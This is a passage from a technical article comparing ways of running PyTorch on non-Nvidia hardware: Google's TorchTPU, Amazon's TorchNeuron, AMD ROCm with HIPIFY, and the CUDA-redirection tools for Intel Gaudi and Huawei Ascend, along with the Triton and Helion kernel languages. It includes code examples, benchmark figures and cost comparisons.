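Fusion made these steps between 1.4 and 2.2 times as fast, so one of the four speedups is slightly below Google's range. Compiling the smallest model made it another six times faster, so `torch.compile` is still worth using for long runs. The eight-chip steps were very slow, and the slides list distributed performance as unfinished.

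For compiled models, TorchTPU takes the graph from TorchDynamo, translates it into StableHLO and passes it to XLA, again bypassing TorchInductor. Google chose XLA because it was already well tested on TPUs and can run calculations while chips exchange data. Google could also reuse code from its eager mode, because compiling a graph is much like deferring every operation in it.

XLA works best when all the chips run the same program, but PyTorch workers often run slightly different code. For instance, the first worker may do extra calculations for a log. If Fused Eager combined those calculations with an exchange between chips, the workers would run different programs and could end up waiting for each other forever. TorchTPU therefore puts each exchange in a separate small program, which prevents the deadlock but also prevents fusion across the exchange.

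### TorchTPU beside TorchNeuron

| | TorchNeuron | TorchTPU |
|---|---|---|
| Default eager mode | One operation at a time, with Python running ahead | The same |
| Fusion in eager mode | Off until the user sets `TORCH_NEURONX_ENABLE_CONCATENATION=1` | Off until the user sets `TORCH_TPU_DEFER_AND_FUSE=1` |
| Operations it can fuse | Those already waiting in the queue | Those it has deliberately held back |
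| Missing operator in eager mode | Runs on the CPU, with a warning | Stops with an error |
| Compiler | Neuron compiler | XLA |
| Languages for custom kernels | NKI | Pallas, JAX and Helion |
| State in late 2026 | Public beta | Open source; some large Google Cloud customers use it in production |

Neither backend fuses operations by default. In an April post, Google promised Fused Eager "with no setup required by the user", but Lukyanenko had to switch it on after the October release (*From CUDA and JAX to TorchTPU*, 2026).

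Lukyanenko's trial is the best independent evidence on fusion. The test program trains a small model to solve a puzzle similar to a Rubik's cube, and it prepares each batch with a long series of tiny operations. Preparation took 61.3 milliseconds per step in the default mode, 29.7 with `torch.compile` and 13.1 with fusion. TorchNeuron might gain less on such a program, because it fuses only operations already in the queue.

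The two backends also treat missing operators differently. On a TPU, the developer gets an error and must deal with the gap immediately, whereas TorchNeuron gives a warning and lets the program finish, perhaps very slowly. TorchNeuron's method is more convenient for a first trial, but an error is better for a long training run because the developer may miss the warning.

Google has published more about which models work. In the spring, its team tried 4,315 models from Hugging Face, and 2,968 (69%) ran. Of the rest, 289 failed because they needed one of 14 missing operators, and 19 hit bugs in TorchTPU. The others failed because of the test scripts, the machines or the models themselves. Excluding those other failures, the share that ran was about 91%. By October, Google had tested the 5,000 most downloaded models, and TorchTPU had about 450 operators.

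TorchTPU is still young, at version 0.2.0 according to Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026). 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google has already tested it on up to 8,000 of its seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs and reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of up to 52% when training the language model Qwen3-8B. Amazon hasn't published a comparable training figure for TorchNeuron.

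New tensor shapes cause recompilation on TPUs too. Google is working on "bounded dynamism", which would let the compiler prepare one program for, say, any text of up to 512 words. It also plans a library of precompiled kernels to shorten the first step.

### AMD's imitation of CUDA

AMD's software platform for its GPUs, ROCm, copies CUDA's programming interface. A developer installs the ROCm build of PyTorch, and the script can stay as it is. The device is still called `cuda`, `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True` on an AMD GPU, and the name `"nccl"` selects AMD's own communication library. A program can distinguish the two makes of GPU by checking `torch.version.hip`, which is empty on an Nvidia build.

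ROCm also helps with custom kernels. AMD's language for them, HIP, is so close to CUDA that a tool called HIPIFY converts much of the code by replacing names:

```
cudaMalloc(&a, bytes);             becomes   hipMalloc(&a, bytes);
cudaDeviceSynchronize();           becomes   hipDeviceSynchronize();
add<<<blocks, 256>>>(a, b, c, n);  stays the same
```

The `add` kernel from the earlier CUDA example needs no changes. PyTorch can run this conversion automatically when a user installs a package that contains CUDA code.

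The conversion works because both companies' GPUs run thousands of threads, but Nvidia's GPUs run them in groups of 32, while AMD's MI300X uses groups of 64. Suppose each thread in a group holds the number 1, and a kernel adds them up in five rounds, combining threads 16 places apart, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. On an Nvidia GPU, this gives the correct total of 32. On the MI300X, the first thread also ends up with 32, but the group's total should be 64. HIPIFY also can't convert instructions written in Nvidia's own assembly language, which are common in the fastest kernels.

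Programmers have to do little work with this approach, but AMD has to supply a counterpart for every important Nvidia library and keep up with Nvidia's changes.

This approach wouldn't suit Trainium, because replacing names can't adapt a CUDA kernel to a chip without threads. Amazon could in principle have named the Trainium device `cuda` in PyTorch alone, but many libraries assume from a working `cuda` device that they can load CUDA kernels, and they would then crash. The separate name `neuron` at least lets such a library choose its plain PyTorch version. Amazon also gains from a design based on compiling graphs, because one compiler and runtime can serve both PyTorch and JAX, as *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU* points out.

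### Replacing CUDA calls while the program runs

Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend are AI accelerators that can't run CUDA kernels. In PyTorch they have their own device names, `hpu` and `npu`. Both companies also offer a tool that redirects a program's CUDA calls, so the developer doesn't have to edit them. On Ascend it takes one extra line:

```python
import torch
import torch.distributed as dist
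from torch_npu.contrib import transfer_to_npu    # ADDED

dist.init_process_group("nccl")    # uses Huawei's library, HCCL
model = Net().cuda()               # goes to the Ascend chip
```

Python lets a running program replace functions. The added line makes the names in `torch.cuda` point to Huawei's functions, and wraps functions such as `torch.ones` to change `device="cuda"` to `device="npu"`. Intel's GPU Migration Toolkit works similarly for Gaudi.

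The tools catch ordinary PyTorch calls, including those inside other Python packages, which a developer editing by hand could easily overlook. They miss code that never calls a replaced function. For example, `if x.device.type == "cuda":` only compares two strings. The tensor is on `npu`, so the comparison is false and the program takes the other branch, possibly without an error. A package with its own compiled CUDA kernels still won't work.

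Some replacements also change the calculation. Huawei's tool replaces `torch.cuda.DoubleTensor`, which holds 64-bit numbers, with a 32-bit tensor. It prints a warning, but a developer who misses it could spend days looking for the cause of the lost precision.

Automatic replacement is most useful for a quick trial or for running somebody else's code once. For a program that a team maintains, `torch.accelerator` is better because the source code then matches what happens when it runs. A team could write a similar wrapper for TorchNeuron, but editing the names is usually safer.

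### Kernels that run on several makers' chips

None of these methods turns a CUDA kernel into a good kernel for a chip without threads. The tile-based language Triton partly solves this problem, because its compiler arranges the threads. Triton's main version supports Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Intel and Huawei maintain versions for their own chips. The same source code can therefore run on several makes of chip, but a kernel tuned for one may be slow on another because the best block size usually differs.

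TorchTPU doesn't use Triton, and Trainium doesn't appear to be a target for it either. A newer language called Helion reaches further. PyTorch's developers created it, and its code looks like ordinary PyTorch:

```python
@helion.kernel()
def add_relu(h: torch.Tensor, b: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    out = torch.empty_like(h)
    for tile in hl.tile(h.size()):
        out[tile] = torch.relu(h[tile] + b[tile])
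    return out
```

Helion turns this into Triton for a GPU or into Pallas, Google's kernel language, for a TPU. It chooses the size of `tile` by trying several versions on the actual chip and keeping the fastest.

One version of the attention code for a TPU loads all the data for a head into on-chip memory, and another fetches it block by block. At about 8,000 tokens, loading everything was 37% faster (892 teraflops against 653). At 32,000 tokens the data no longer fit, so only the block-by-block version worked. A person writing directly in Pallas would have to write and maintain both.

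PyTorch's *Helion on TPU* compares 16 Helion kernels with the code that `torch.compile` produces on a TPU. Helion was faster on nine and slower on seven, and was 1.12 times as fast on average. Much of that average comes from attention, where Helion took 19.7 milliseconds and the compiled version took 88.3. On layer normalization, a simpler and very common step, Helion took 1.13 milliseconds and the compiled version took 0.78. A portable kernel language is therefore most useful for the few operations that a compiler can't rearrange by itself.

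Helion doesn't appear to have a Trainium backend yet, but one should be feasible because Helion already supports TPUs, which resemble Trainium more than they resemble GPUs. Both TPUs and Trainium execute instructions in order on large blocks of data and rely on software to move data into fast memory. A Helion compiler that produced NKI code would let one kernel run on GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. For now, a team that uses all three has to maintain a separate NKI version.

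### The routes compared

| | Device name | Edits to a GPU script | Existing CUDA kernels | Openness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon TorchNeuron | `neuron` | Device names, and the compiler backend if used | Rewrite, usually in NKI | Backend open; compiler and runtime belong to AWS | Public beta |
| Google TorchTPU | `tpu` | Device names; three lines in Google's distributed example | Rewrite in Pallas or Helion | Backend and XLA open; TPU runtime closed | Open source since October |
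| AMD ROCm | `cuda` | Usually none | HIPIFY converts many; the fastest need work by hand | Mostly open | Established, and part of PyTorch's main code |
| Intel Gaudi | `hpu` | One import or setting with the migration tool | Rewrite | Backend open; compiler closed | Available, but Intel is turning to GPUs for its next AI chips |
| Huawei Ascend | `npu` | One import with the migration tool | Rewrite | Backend open; Huawei promised in 2025 to open more | In use, mainly in China |

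A program that uses only standard operations needs little editing to run on any of these chips. The choice of chip matters more to a team that has written many CUDA kernels of its own. For that team, AMD is by far the easiest alternative to Nvidia.

### Whether the backends help one another

Work on one backend can benefit the others if it goes into PyTorch itself. For example, autoloading spares Trainium users an import line, and PyTorch's tutorial on the feature uses the Gaudi and Ascend packages as its examples. The reserved slot, PrivateUse1, is also useful to much smaller projects. One developer used it to connect PyTorch to WebGPU, a standard for running GPU code in web browsers, and called the process "quite convenient" in *TorchTPU*, a forum thread that mji started.

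Changes made to a program for one chip can also help on another. Lukyanenko's training code needed four changes before it would run on a TPU. These included removing two operations whose output size depends on the data and 12 places per step where Python waited for a number from the chip. The changes should all help on Trainium, where changing shapes and waiting for the chip cause the same problems. Similarly, a developer who replaces `"cuda"` with `torch.accelerator` for one chip doesn't have to repeat that edit for the next.

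Code that uses the device name `cuda` works on AMD's GPUs, so AMD's approach gives developers no reason to remove the name. Amazon's customers still have to remove it to run the code on Trainium. The tools for Gaudi and Ascend also leave the original source unchanged.

Each chipmaker also has to write its own operators and tune its own kernels. Neither a CUDA kernel nor a Pallas kernel written for a TPU can be used on Trainium. Ibarra and colleagues report that support for new models in vLLM and SGLang still concentrates on Nvidia, with "passable" coverage for AMD. They expect TPUs to be covered too, now that both programs can reuse more of their ordinary PyTorch code on TPUs.

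### Who has moved so far

Lukyanenko, an individual developer, used AI coding agents to write and profile the port. The first working version, on four TPU v6e chips, took 234.8 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 142.7 on an Nvidia A100. Turning on fusion cut the TPU time to 176.5 seconds, and rewriting the attention step cut it to 132.

Attention was slow because the model used blocks of only 32 numbers, while the TPU multiplies on a grid of 128 × 128 circuits. Trainium's tensor engine has a grid of the same size, so a model designed for GPUs could also leave much of it unused. The final result is less impressive than it looks, because it took four TPU chips to beat one GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

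Large customers have switched chips to lower their costs. Ibarra and colleagues tested Google's Ironwood chip with vLLM on TorchTPU, serving a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. At 100 tokens a second for each user, they estimated the cost at $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 on Nvidia's B200. Reaching that result took hundreds of hours of engineering. Nvidia's GB300 was still about 30% better value at medium response times when it used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses. Google's software for outside customers didn't yet have a fully optimized version of that feature.

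Use of TPUs was growing before any of this software was public. According to the April slides, customers' use of cloud TPUs, measured in chip-hours, had grown eightfold in 12 months. Anthropic alone has committed to more than a million TPUs and also uses Trainium, so at least one large developer runs its models on several makers' chips. For smaller companies, the evidence is still a handful of cases such as Zenteiq.ai, an Indian model developer that reported more than four times its previous inference throughput with Google's TorchTPU-based software.
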